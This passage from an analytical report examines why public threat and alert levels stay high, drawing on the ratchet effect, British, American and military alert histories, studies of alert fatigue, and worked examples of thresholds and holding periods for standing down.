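Economists have studied the same question on a larger scale by asking why governments that grow in wars and depressions don't shrink back afterwards. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, compiled British government spending from 1890 to 1955 and found that it rose in steps. They called this the displacement effect. A war pushes taxes up, the taxes stay higher when the war ends, and the government finds new uses for the revenue. They also reported that the direct costs of war and lasting influences such as population could not together fully explain the pattern.

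Later tests have had mixed results. The effect appears to have been brief in Britain and West Germany after the world wars and weaker in the United States, according to the summary of Richard Musgrave's work in Perlego's *Public Expenditure*. In *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, Henry and Olekalns (2010) used data going back to 1836 and found four breaks in the ratio of British government spending to national income, two of which coincided with major upheavals.

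Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the idea its better-known name, the ratchet effect, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs studied the scope of government as well as its budget, and stressed ideology, arguing that people who have lived through a crisis come to accept powers they would previously have resisted. Tyler Cowen's main objection, quoted in Econlib (2014), is that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a mild depression in the 1930s, but still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914.

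Supporters are still extending the theory. In *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, Hall and Yonk (2025) introduce four new papers in a journal published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank to which both belong. One paper, on relations between the United States and China, argues that the ratchet is stronger where two countries treat each other's expansions as crises, since neither gets a calm period in which to cut back. Another, by Christopher Coyne and Hall, uses ideology to explain why nuclear arsenals shrank from the mid-1960s. Even very large crisis measures can evidently be undone. But if ideology explains both growth and shrinkage, the theory is not much help in forecasting when a given measure will end unless somebody measures the ideology beforehand.

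The UK's national threat level has returned to Substantial after every completed high spell, whereas the theory predicts that each crisis would leave it a step higher than before. The theory is a better guide to response levels and spending than to the published level, because staff and budgets don't fall automatically when JTAC lowers the level, and the people who work in a protective programme have reason to defend it.

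### Alarm as a political asset

People have long suspected politicians of raising alerts for their own benefit. When the British government sent troops to Heathrow Airport in early 2003, critics called it a tactic to build support for invading Iraq. Cabinet minutes reported by the Express & Star (2024) show that ministers privately dismissed the charge as "absurd but not surprising". The minutes also show that ministers thought the government and the public would have to learn not to overreact to such threats.

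The best-known evidence for the suspicion comes from the United States. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) describes how Robb Willer, then a graduate student at Cornell University, compared the dates of government terror warnings reported in the Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's polls on President George W. Bush. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of nearly three points after a warning, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*.

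Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, tested the same idea with a different method and did not find the effect. They compared survey respondents interviewed just before and just after each of six alerts or similar warnings. Five of the six increased concern about terrorism. Leaving out the alert that came with the Iraq war, the average increase was five percentage points, and it disappeared within a week. Bush's approval rose distinctly only after the alert of 17 March 2003, which coincided with his ultimatum to Saddam Hussein. Some of the samples were small, but the result suggests that the public rallied to the president's action rather than to the alert itself.

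By the spring of 2004, fear of another attack was hurting Bush in Michigan, where Davis and Silver ran most of their surveys. Of the people who were not at all concerned about an attack, 59% approved of him, compared with 29% of those who were very concerned. Willer and Adams (2008), in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, found something similar in an experiment on 1,282 Americans, half of whom read a news story about an imminent al-Qaeda attack. The story had no overall effect on which candidate people preferred, but it reduced support among moderates for John McCain, the candidate of Bush's party.

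Politicians may time alerts for political gain even if alerts don't produce any. Whitaker's 2012 dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, found that warnings tended to come when Bush's approval was low, and that press coverage became more favourable after them. In Whitaker's experiments, people's reactions to news of terrorist threats did not affect their approval of the president. The timing might also explain part of Willer's three-point rise, because approval that has dipped often recovers by itself.

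Even if Willer is right, political advantage is a poor explanation of slow lowering. An advantage that fades in days gives a politician a reason to raise the level often, but a level that is already high can't go up much further. A cynical government would therefore want short alerts with calm in between, rather than five years at Severe or above, as happened between 2014 and 2019.

### Testing the explanations on the Critical level

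JTAC has raised the national level to Critical four times, and the level stayed there for three, four, four and two days respectively. Any general explanation of why levels come down slowly has to account for these exceptions.

| Explanation | What to expect at Severe | What to expect at Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet is slow evidence | Months of waiting | Days of waiting, because an imminent threat shows itself or fades quickly |
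| Officials fear blame | Very long stays | Long stays, because an attack just after a reduction would look worst here |
| Organisations keep crisis gains | Each crisis leaves the level or its measures higher | The measures outlast the level |
| Politicians profit from alarm | Frequent short raises | Short raises, timed to suit ministers |
| Visible costs force a decision | Long stays, because the costs are scattered and hidden | Short stays when the measures are conspicuous |

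The blame model fits the evidence poorly. Political use fits how short the alerts were, but not when the May 2017 alert ended. JTAC ended it twelve days before polling day, when a government hoping to gain from alarm would have wanted to keep it.

The evidence model can explain why the level comes down quickly from Critical and slowly from Severe. The wait depends on the difference between the attack rates expected with and without the threat, and at Critical that difference is very large. If a terrorist cell on the run would strike within three days on average, four quiet days cut the odds that it exists to about a quarter of what they were. Arrests lower the odds even faster, and in both 2017 cases the government cited police progress when it lowered the level.

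The definition of Critical also helps bring the level down, because it refers to an attack in the near future and stops applying unless new intelligence arrives. The pre-2006 definition, as quoted by the Intelligence and Security Committee, set an explicit time limit, requiring terrorists to be planning an attack "within a matter of days (up to two weeks)". But no stay at Critical has lasted even a third of that time, so something other than the wording must have decided when each one ended.

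One candidate is Operation Temperer, the plan under which soldiers take over guard duties from armed police. The government drew it up in 2015, after the attacks in Paris that January, and has activated it twice, after the Manchester and Parsons Green bombings of 2017. The Home Office's *Operation Temperer Factsheet* (2024) describes it as "large-scale, time-limited military assistance" to the police. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Counter-terrorism* (2017), a written answer to Parliament, the activation after Manchester involved about 980 military personnel and 390 Ministry of Defence police.

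Everyone can see the burden of posting soldiers outside public buildings, and the army had reasons to want them back. According to Forces News' *Operation Temperer*, army leaders had worried about overstretch, morale and how anyone would decide when to end the operation. When the plan first leaked, the press reported reluctance to commit large numbers of troops to "indefinite tasking", a phrase repeated in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2015). RUSI's *It's right to have soldiers on the streets* (2017) expressed a similar view from outside, and its title continues "but not in the long term". At Severe, thousands of site operators each pay for a few guards, and they have no equivalent of the army's leaders to object on their behalf.

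The dates don't support this explanation. Temperer did not exist in 2006 or 2007, yet the stays at Critical in those years lasted three and four days, compared with four and two days for the stays with troops. (The 2006 alert did, however, cause conspicuous chaos at the airports.) The order of events in May 2017 doesn't fit either. JTAC lowered the level on Saturday 27 May, but the soldiers began to stand down only at midnight on the Monday, after the bank holiday weekend, and then over three days, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2017). Forces News' *Troops In Operation Temperer Stood Down* had them all back at their bases by the end of Thursday. A government that had lowered the level to get rid of the troops would be unlikely to have kept them out for most of another week. It also had no bill to worry about yet, since the Ministry of Defence was still working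 out the operation's cost in July.

France also poses a problem for the theory. It put soldiers on its streets in January 2015 and kept them there for years, so a visible deployment can itself become permanent.

The narrow definition and the arrests together explain the short periods at Critical better than the visible burden of the measures does. That burden may still explain why the troops left within days of the reduction instead of staying at Severe, where the official description of the response level would have allowed additional protection. Four cases can't separate these influences cleanly, because in Britain the most narrowly defined level also has the most conspicuous measures. A better test would be a conspicuous measure tied to a broadly defined level.

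In 2024, almost seven years after Temperer was last used, the Home Office was still holding about 1,500 personnel at heightened readiness for it. The growth-after-crisis theory predicts this, although keeping a reserve is also a reasonable response to having needed one twice in four months.

### Which delays are faults

The two-rate formula limits how long one attack can justify keeping the level at Severe. If the odds were below the threshold for Severe the day before the attack, a quiet period of ln(H/L)/(H−L) years is always enough to bring them back below it, provided the analyst uses the same threshold for raising and lowering the level. It will usually take less time, because the attack may have pushed the odds only slightly above the threshold. Staying at Severe longer requires either new evidence of danger or a stricter standard for lowering the level than for raising it.

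New evidence is a good reason to keep a level high. A stricter standard for lowering the level than for raising it can be another, if changing levels is itself expensive. A venue that has to retrain staff and rewrite rosters at every change is better off with some gap between the two standards (hysteresis), but someone should be able to state the size of the gap and what it saves. A gap that exists because someone would have to sign off on a reduction is a fault, and so is a delay caused by leaving foiled plots out of the count. In the example, leaving them out adds 11 months, and correcting the count takes almost no effort.

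High potential losses justify keeping measures in place, and the response level reflects this openly. Letting those losses inflate the threat level is a mistake, because all organisations then receive the same exaggerated estimate and can't correct for it, whether their measures are cheap or expensive.

JTAC kept the threat level at Severe for 535 days, from January 2010 to July 2011, about 200 days longer than a single attack would justify at rates of 2 and 0.5 attacks a year. This doesn't show that JTAC waited too long, because the rates are invented and JTAC was responding to a series of events, which can justify a longer wait than one attack. To judge the delay, an outsider would need to know roughly what rates JTAC had in mind, whether it counted plots the police had stopped, and when the last worrying evidence arrived. JTAC could have recorded all three when it raised the level or at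 later reviews.

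## What a permanently high level does to attention and budgets

A level that stays up after the danger has passed can do harm, because people may stop responding to it while organisations go on paying for measures they no longer need. Evidence from Britain is limited because sites keep their measures secret. The United States ran a colour-coded terrorism scale from 2002 to 2011, and Congress had its auditors ask federal agencies, states and cities what they did and spent during three of the alerts.

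### The American colours

President George W. Bush set up the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002 with five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a January 2008 briefing for Congress, the secretary of homeland security chose the level after consulting other senior officials. Federal agencies had to apply the protective measures listed for each colour, but the measures were only advice for states, cities and companies.

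Officials considered how credible, corroborated, specific and imminent a threat was, and how grave its consequences might be, which a British threat level is supposed to leave out. They also considered how vulnerable likely targets were, so better protection could lower the alert colour even if the terrorists' plans had not changed.

The Department of Homeland Security's official chronology has 17 entries. The first is the launch at yellow, and the other 16 are changes, eight up and eight down.

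| Raised | Where | Days | Reason given for lowering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Sep 2002 | Whole country | 14 | Anniversary of the 2001 attacks over, possible plots disrupted |
| 7 Feb 2003 | Whole country | 20 | Hajj over, counter-terrorism action taken |
| 17 Mar 2003 | Whole country | 30 | Review of intelligence |
| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 | Fewer warning signs, Memorial Day over |
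| 21 Dec 2003 | Whole country | 19 | Threat diminished, holidays over |
| 1 Aug 2004 | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 | Permanent protective measures in place |
| 7 Jul 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | Long-term protective measures in place |
| 10 Aug 2006 | Aviation | 3 at red for flights from the UK | Orange afterwards, like all other flights |

Some dates differ between sources. The Congressional Research Service dates the end of the third alert to 11 April 2003, but GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), the congressional auditors' report on the system, gives 16 April, as does the department.

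The five national orange alerts lasted 93 days in total, about 3% of the system's life, and the whole country never returned to orange after January 2004. Orange therefore never became the permanent national level, perhaps partly because officials had tied four of the five alerts to an anniversary, a pilgrimage or a holiday, which gave them an obvious time to end the alert.

The department never lowered the national level from yellow to blue or green. The country spent 97% of the time at yellow, which was described as elevated and officially meant a "significant" risk of attack.

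The financial and transit alerts ended for a different reason. In November 2004 the department pointed to "permanent protective measures in place that did not exist before August 1", and in August 2005 it gave much the same explanation for transit. This was consistent with a scale that counted vulnerability, but it means the department lowered the colour because the protective measures were staying in place. A test for ratcheting that used only the dates would miss this and record two complete recoveries.

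The alert level for aviation also stayed high. The department raised it on the day British police broke up the airliner plot, and three days later it lowered the level for flights from the UK from red to orange. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), a web page dated 2 November 2010, still listed all domestic and international flights at orange, where aviation had been for more than 1,500 days. In the meantime, JTAC had lowered the British level to Substantial and raised it again. The chronology gives no reason for keeping flights at orange and lists no later reduction before the department replaced the colours in 2011 with alerts that expire.

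### What an orange alert cost

Two large cost estimates circulated in 2003, and GAO found serious faults in both. The US Conference of Mayors calculated that localities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week during the March and April alert. It had asked its members "What are you spending extra per week?" without telling them what to include, and only 145 of 1,185 cities answered. It checked none of the answers and published the total ten days into the 30-day alert.

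The other estimate, $1 billion a week for the nation, came from a director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The director divided the money Congress appropriated for Operation Liberty Shield, a domestic protection plan for the Iraq war, by the number of weeks the operation lasted. The estimate is therefore based on appropriations rather than spending, and the plan included wartime measures that an ordinary orange alert would not.

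GAO's own figures are smaller and vary widely. It sent questionnaires about the last three national alerts to 28 federal agencies and to 56 states and territories; 26 agencies and 43 states and territories replied. Sixteen agencies reported extra costs for at least one alert, and their daily averages ranged from $190 to $3.7 million. Fifteen agencies reported costs for both of the first two alerts, and for 13 of them these costs totaled less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year.

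States could claim some of their costs back. For the 40 days of those two alerts, claims for state agencies ranged from about $7,900 to $8 million per state, and claims for local governments from $2,800 to $28 million. The claims were incomplete because they left out training and equipment. One state estimated its costs at $3.7 million for the first alert but could document only $1.3 million. GAO warned against adding up the claims. The Congressional Research Service reported that random car searches at Atlanta's airport alone cost $180,000 a month.

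These figures make an orange alert look cheap for the federal government, partly because most agencies said they kept security high whatever the colour. Daily costs fell between the first and third alerts at 11 of the 15 agencies that reported costs for both. Five of those 11 said they had kept strengthening their everyday security, so they had less to add at each new alert.

The recorded cost of alerts can therefore fall while total spending rises. Suppose an agency adds 20 guards for a 30-day alert, which is 600 guard-days, and then keeps 15 of them. The next 30-day alert needs only five more guards, or 150 guard-days, so it appears to cost a quarter as much. But the 15 who stayed add 5,475 guard-days a year, which nobody records as a cost of the alert.

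Much of the remaining cost also never appeared in the accounts, because organisations borrowed staff from other work. Ten federal agencies and 13 states told GAO they had done this. One agency said it was less able to deter crimes other than terrorism as a result, and seven had postponed or cancelled activities such as staff training. Missed training is harder to make up after a four-year alert than after a ten-day one.

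Even less is known about the benefits. During the third alert, the department asked 33 of 40 states what security measures they had taken but asked only eight whether the measures had worked. It had a rough idea of what guards cost but almost no information on the share of attacks they stop, and the earlier rule for deciding whether guards are worth paying for needs both.

### American bases at Bravo

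The US military protects its bases under five force protection conditions, from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta. These are response levels, not threat levels. Alpha is meant to be sustainable indefinitely. According to the 452nd Air Mobility Wing's *Force Protection Condition* (2020), an Air Force notice, units should be able to maintain Bravo only "for weeks", after which it may affect operations and relations with local authorities.

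Accounts differ on how long bases have spent at Bravo. The U.S. Army's *A community member’s guide to understanding FPCON* puts the level at Bravo or higher since 2001, and Military.com's *Force Protection Condition Levels (FPCON)* also describes Bravo as the general baseline since soon after the September 2001 attacks. Reports written at the time contradict both. Ary (2011), in *AEDC at Force Protection Condition Bravo*, reported that Northern Command, which is responsible for bases in the United States, raised them from Alpha to Bravo that May. Grand Forks Air Force Base's *Grand Forks adjusts force protection condition* (2011) announced the same move in September, so at least that base had returned to Alpha in between.

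Pellerin (2015) reported another move from Alpha to Bravo across the continental United States in May 2015, and Air Force Magazine described Alpha as the baseline until then. The reports from the time deserve more weight, because bases already at Bravo could not have moved up to it.

The 2015 rise is more likely to have started a long stay. Northern Command cited no specific threat, and its spokeswoman told Air Force Magazine that the commander wanted to remind troops to stay vigilant. Two months later, Armagno told staff at a Florida base to expect the measures to continue for "the foreseeable future" (*Team Patrick-Cape needs to maintain current FPCON level*, 2015). On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, a US official said that all American bases were at Bravo, according to RBC-Ukraine's *After Iran strikes, US raises threat level at bases worldwide* (2026).

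Not every base has stayed at Bravo for eleven unbroken years. The Marianas Business Journal reported that the command on Guam announced a move from Alpha to Bravo on 1 March 2026. It also reported an identical move on a 14 June, so the command's bases must have returned to Alpha between the two dates.

Alert levels stay high for long periods partly because of who may change them. According to Military.com, local commanders can raise the level above the one Northern Command has set but can't lower it below that. GAO found a similar rule in three civilian agencies, which could raise their own levels independently but generally couldn't take a building below the level set by the agency's head. So a commander whose base is quiet has to wait for someone responsible for hundreds of bases to lower the level.

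A long stay at Bravo also leaves commanders with few higher levels to use. The next level, Charlie, means that an attack is likely, and bases may send nonessential staff home. In January 2020, when tension with Iran rose, Northern Command added measures across its bases, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Bases Beef Up Security as Iran Standoff Intensifies* (2020). Wigglesworth's *US military bases step up security measures as war against Iran continues* (2026) reports that the command ordered 11 more in March 2026. Camp Pendleton in California moved to "Bravo+", according to SanDiegoRed's *Camp Pendleton Moves to Heightened Security Status Amid Rising Tensions* (2026), so the official level no longer showed how much protection was in force. In an undated notice, *USNORTHCOM announces additional security measures at installations*, U.S. Northern Command promised to keep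 such additions "for as long as they are necessary", a phrase that doesn't specify what would allow bases to remove them.

### Shields Up

In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Shields Up campaign. CISA (2022) cited "heightened geopolitical tensions" and advised organisations to be more vigilant, prepare to respond quickly, follow good security practice, keep up with current threats and share information about them more readily.

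The campaign had no lower level to return to. Peterson (2022), a specialist in industrial control systems, asked CISA's director, Jen Easterly, when the shields would come down. Easterly suggested that they might never come down and that the agency might move to a "Shields Normal" instead. In June 2022 Easterly and Chris Inglis, then national cyber director, called the heightened state a "new normal" in a CyberScoop opinion article. Inglis answered the same question a week later with "we'll never not defend ourselves in cyberspace", as MeriTalk (2022) reported.

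Peterson criticised CISA for tying practices that organisations always need to one particular threat. Of the actions CISA recommended, only closer monitoring and a lower threshold for reporting were specific to a period of higher danger. If CISA had announced those two separately, it could have withdrawn them later without appearing to tell anyone to weaken their passwords.

On the undated web page for its *Shields Up* campaign, CISA advises every organisation to adopt a "heightened posture". The page's quick tips include using antivirus software, checking website addresses and remembering to log off, which are sensible precautions at any threat level.

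### Distrust, habituation and exhaustion

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two different effects. *Distrust* builds when warnings keep proving wrong, so people hear the next one but doubt it. *Habituation* is a fading response to an unchanging signal, and it can happen even if the signal is perfectly accurate.

The officials who told GAO about "code-orange alert fatigue" meant that staying at orange for more than a few days drained their security resources. This kind of exhaustion can affect even staff who believe every warning and notice every sign.

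Tornado warnings provide the best-known field evidence of distrust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether casualties were higher where a larger share of warnings had been false. With other influences held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. These effects are large, but the study used casualty records and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

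In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. The rate of false alarms varied between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

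Later surveys disagree. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter. In both studies, people's beliefs about the ratio did not match the actual ratio, which makes it hard to argue that they track false alarms and discount warnings accordingly.

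People would be unwise to discount tornado warnings much. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but that still leaves a one-in-four chance of a tornado, and spending a few minutes in a basement is little trouble. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may seriously reduce trust in warnings in some places but don't necessarily do so.

The evidence on habituation comes from another field, computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated computer warnings over a five-day week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a second experiment, 102 people received warnings about app permissions on their phones for three weeks. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance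 kept changing.

### How far this carries over to terrorism

A tornado warning covers a small area for less than an hour, and afterwards people know whether a tornado came, whereas a terrorism level covers a country for months. If nothing happens, the public often can't tell whether the threat was exaggerated or the police stopped it, so there is no agreed count of false alarms. The tornado studies are therefore most relevant to short, specific alerts, such as the 2004 warning to financial firms or a British move to Critical.

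The tornado-warning studies are the least relevant to a permanent level, because a tornado warning always ends. The phone experiment is closer to a fixed sign at a gate, but it lasted three weeks and its warnings required a decision. None of these studies followed anything like four years at orange, so applying their findings to a permanent level is extrapolation.

Surveys offer, at best, suggestive evidence that people get used to terrorism alerts. Davis and Silver found that the rise in concern disappeared within a week. Most national alerts lasted longer than that, so people may have become used to the alert, but they may also have calmed down because nothing happened. According to the Congressional Research Service, Tom Ridge, then secretary of homeland security, was already worried about the system's credibility in June 2003, a week after the fourth alert ended.

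A permanently raised level may also frighten some people while others ignore it. Eisenman and colleagues (2009), in *Terrorism-Related Fear and Avoidance Behavior in a Multiethnic Urban Population*, surveyed residents of Los Angeles County by telephone and asked them the colour of the current national alert level. People with mental illness or disabilities, members of several ethnic minorities and non-citizens tended to name a higher level. They also worried more about terrorism and avoided more activities because of it. The survey can't show whether perceiving a higher level caused the fear, since people who are already anxious may guess a higher colour.

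### What a high level can buy

Many institutions found the colours useful even if the public didn't. Some cities gave officers no leave and switched on surveillance cameras at orange, and Maryland adopted a list of measures that the American Red Cross had written for every colour. A steady high level suits such institutions because they can hire and train people for it instead of paying overtime each time the level changes. Two states told GAO they had to add many measures during alerts because they could not afford high security all the time. A permanently high response level may be cheaper for organisations that can afford it.

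Alerts can also have benefits unrelated to terrorism. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok 2005) compared daily crime in Washington, DC at orange and at yellow from March 2002 to July 2003. The city put more police on the streets at orange, and there were about seven fewer crimes a day, a fall of 6.6%. In the police district around the National Mall, the fall was about 15%. Most of the effect remained after adjusting for Metro ridership, which was included because crime might have fallen if there were fewer tourists and so fewer potential victims.

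The study is good evidence for more police but a weaker argument for a permanent alert, because it compared days within short alerts with the ordinary days around them, when the extra officers had gone back to their usual duties. A city that wants those officers every day can hire them without telling residents that an attack is likely.

Permanent measures make the most sense when they are cheap and useful against many dangers, like most of the Shields Up advice. An organisation can make them part of its normal routine without keeping the threat level permanently high, and reserve the alert for days when it wants people to do something extra.

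### Detecting fatigue at a site

An operator can start by asking a few staff, without notice, what the current level is and what it requires of them. If they don't know, the level is no longer guiding their work.

Unannounced tests measure behaviour more directly. A venue might leave a harmless unattended bag and record whether anyone reports it, repeating the test through the year while the alert level stays the same. If staff report 16 of 20 bags in one quarter and 12 of 20 in another, the sample is small enough that the difference could easily be chance. The same fall in the reporting rate with 40 bags per quarter, from 32 to 24, is about twice its standard error and worth acting on. Counting genuine reports of suspicious behaviour is easier but less reliable, because they should also fall when there is less to report.

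The remedy depends on the cause, and the operator can learn something about the cause by changing one thing at a time. The table lists the results expected from each effect, based on the definitions above.

| Observation | Distrust | Habituation | Exhaustion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff know the current level | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| A new sign or a different routine | Little effect | Performance recovers, at least for a while | Little effect |
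| A specific explanation of the threat | Helps if staff believe it | May help briefly | Little effect |
| More staff or fewer shifts | Little effect | Little effect | Performance recovers |

Armagno said the purpose of Bravo was to carry out random anti-terrorism measures at unpredictable intervals. This is a reasonable defence against habituation, and the phone experiment supports it, but it will not help guards who are tired. To detect fatigue, the operator should compare overtime, sick leave and cancelled training with the months before the level rose.

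Unofficial levels are another sign. If managers have started using labels like "Bravo+", or send out extra measures while the level stays the same, staff are already taking their instructions from something other than the official level. The same is true if the level rises and nobody can name anything the site did differently that day.

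## Writing the criteria for standing down

A stand-down criterion must specify which indicators count, how far they must fall, how long they must stay that low, how many steps the level then drops, and who has to prove what. Texas water suppliers, American nuclear plants and some volcano observatories already put at least part of this in writing, and a drafter can borrow from all of them.

### Rules already in use

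Texas requires its water suppliers to keep drought contingency plans, which tighten restrictions in stages as supplies run down. The state's rule calls for "specific criteria for the initiation and termination of drought response stages" and an explanation of the reasoning behind them, according to a 1999 text attached to the San Jacinto River Authority's *Appendix K GRP Schedule* (2022). The Texas Administrative Code also requires wholesale suppliers to have procedures for telling customers when a stage starts or ends.

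Texas's checklist for drought plans treats the criteria for starting and ending a stage as a single item. TRWD's *Drought Contingency and Emergency Water Management Plan* (2024), from the district that supplies the Fort Worth area, lists the section that meets each requirement on the checklist, so a missing end criterion would be easy to spot. The model plan from TCEQ (2005), the state's environmental regulator, has a blank for the official who checks supply or demand at a stated interval and determines when each stage begins or ends. In LNRA's *Drought Contingency Plan* (2024), from a river authority on the Texas coast, that official is the general manager. Texas plans commonly end a stage once all its triggering conditions have ceased for a set number of consecutive days, and the stage below then takes effect.

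American nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes of rising severity: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Each plant writes thresholds for these classes, such as a radiation reading, using guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. NEI (2012) allows a plant to move down when the condition behind the highest class "no longer exists, and other site-specific downgrading requirements are met". It also recommends what to do in each case.

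| Class | When the condition no longer exists |
| --- | --- |
| Unusual Event | End the emergency |
| Alert | Move to a lower class or end the emergency |
| Site Area Emergency, no long-term damage | Move to a lower class or end the emergency |
| Site Area Emergency, long-term damage | End the emergency and enter recovery |
| General Emergency | End the emergency and enter recovery |

NUREG-0654, the 1980 government guidance that the classes come from, also requires the operator to explain a decision to close out an Alert or recommend a lower class. The operator gives authorities outside the plant a verbal summary and then a written one.

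NEI (2024) deleted the table from the next revision after users reported that it was not useful. An earlier NEI draft of that revision kept the sentence about the condition no longer existing, and told plants to put adequate guidance on downgrading into their own procedures. The US nuclear regulator endorsed the finished revision in September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). So even though the nuclear industry specifies its thresholds for raising the emergency level down to the instrument reading, it leaves much of the detail on lowering the level to individual plants.

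Volcano observatories vary more. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared schemes from 11 countries and found that they commonly contain typical warning signs, the volcano's current status, recommended actions, a time frame and a number or colour. The list does not include conditions for lowering the alert. The scheme that scientists wrote for Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 kept the higher levels in force for three days to a week after activity had declined, to guard against a lull before an eruption.

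Winson and colleagues also compiled the best record of what happens when scientists lower an alert. They examined 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. Only five began after the observatory had raised the alert and then lowered it. In about 39% of cases the observatory never raised the alert, and in another 39% it did so only after the eruption had started. Nearly 60 alerts, a third of those in the study, ended with no eruption in the following 30 days. Observatories therefore lowered about 64 alerts ahead of any eruption and were wrong about five of them, or 8%.

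The low error rate is reassuring about lowering alerts, but it may be low because observatories waited a long time after the activity had faded, which the study did not measure. The study also recommends that observatories raise alerts on weaker evidence. If they do, more alerts will end without an eruption, and the rules for lowering them will matter more.

### Which indicators count

The simplest criteria for lowering a level are the indicators that justified raising it. If a level went up because the number of plots grew, it should come down when that number falls. A system that raises on one kind of evidence and lowers on another can leave a level high after the original reason has gone.

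Indicators also have to be available in time. In 2024, NEI removed a threshold based on the radioactivity of liquid samples, partly because collecting and analysing a sample could take several hours, while regulations give operators 15 minutes to classify an emergency. A rule for lowering the level can use slower evidence, but an annual figure is too slow if the level is supposed to change monthly.

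The number of reports of suspicious behaviour and the number of investigations depend on how hard people are looking as well as on the danger. A drafter can partly correct for this by combining reports with the unannounced tests described earlier and dividing the number of investigations by the number of staff.

If every indicator must clear before the alert level can be lowered, each added indicator makes lowering it harder, even when the addition seems prudent. If each of four indicators is below its threshold in 80% of calm months, independently of the others, all four are below together in only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of calm months. With six indicators, the figure is 26%. One alternative is to choose a lead indicator for lowering the level and let any other indicator block the reduction only if it is high enough to justify raising the level by itself.

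The last question about indicators is whether to include consequences. In 2013, Indonesian scientists did not put Sinabung volcano on the highest alert while it was sending ash 7 to 10 kilometres up, because few people on the ground were at risk. They waited until a dangerous collapse of the lava dome was likely. Winson and colleagues took this as a sign that observatories consider the local population when setting levels, even where the scheme describes only the hazard. The decision was sensible, but nobody could have predicted it from a criterion based only on earthquakes and gas. If the people who set a level will weigh consequences anyway, the drafter should either include consequences in the criterion or move them to the response level, where organisations can weigh them openly.

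### How far and for how long

The next two choices are the gap between the raising and lowering thresholds (hysteresis) and the holding period, which is how long the indicator must stay below the lower threshold.

Suppose a transport operator counts credible reports of hostile surveillance and sets its response level to High in any month with 20 or more. Under a single-threshold rule, the level returns to Normal in any month with fewer than 20. Under a combined rule, it returns to Normal only in the third consecutive month with fewer than 15. The figures below are invented. H marks a month at High, and for simplicity each month's count determines that month's level.

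| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 reports | 12 | 16 | 21 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 23 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Single threshold | | | H | | H | | H | | | | | |
| Combined rule | | | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Year 2 reports | 14 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
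| Single threshold | | | | | H | | | | H | | | |
| Combined rule | | | | | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | |

The single threshold changes the level ten times in two years. Three of its five reductions are flickers, meaning the operator reverses them within three months. The combined rule changes the level four times and produces no flickers, but it keeps the level at High for 17 months instead of five.

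Whether those 12 extra months were wasted depends on what the operator thinks was happening. Five fell in lulls between peaks, and returning to Normal then would have been a mistake if the same hostile group was behind both peaks. The other seven came after the last peak of a run.

Separating the gap from the holding period shows which one does the work.

| The level comes down after | Changes | Flickers | Months at High |
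| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month below 20 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| One month below 15 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Three months below 20 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Three months below 15 | 4 | 0 | 17 |

The gap alone and the holding period alone each remove four changes and two flickers, but the gap does it with four fewer months at High. Using both removes another two changes at the price of eight more months than the gap alone. If each change costs less than one month at High, the single threshold is the cheapest rule for this series. If a change costs between one and four months at High, the gap alone is cheapest, and above four months it is worth adding the hold. (This counts only money. An operator who believes that the extra months at High prevent attacks should subtract that benefit from their cost.)

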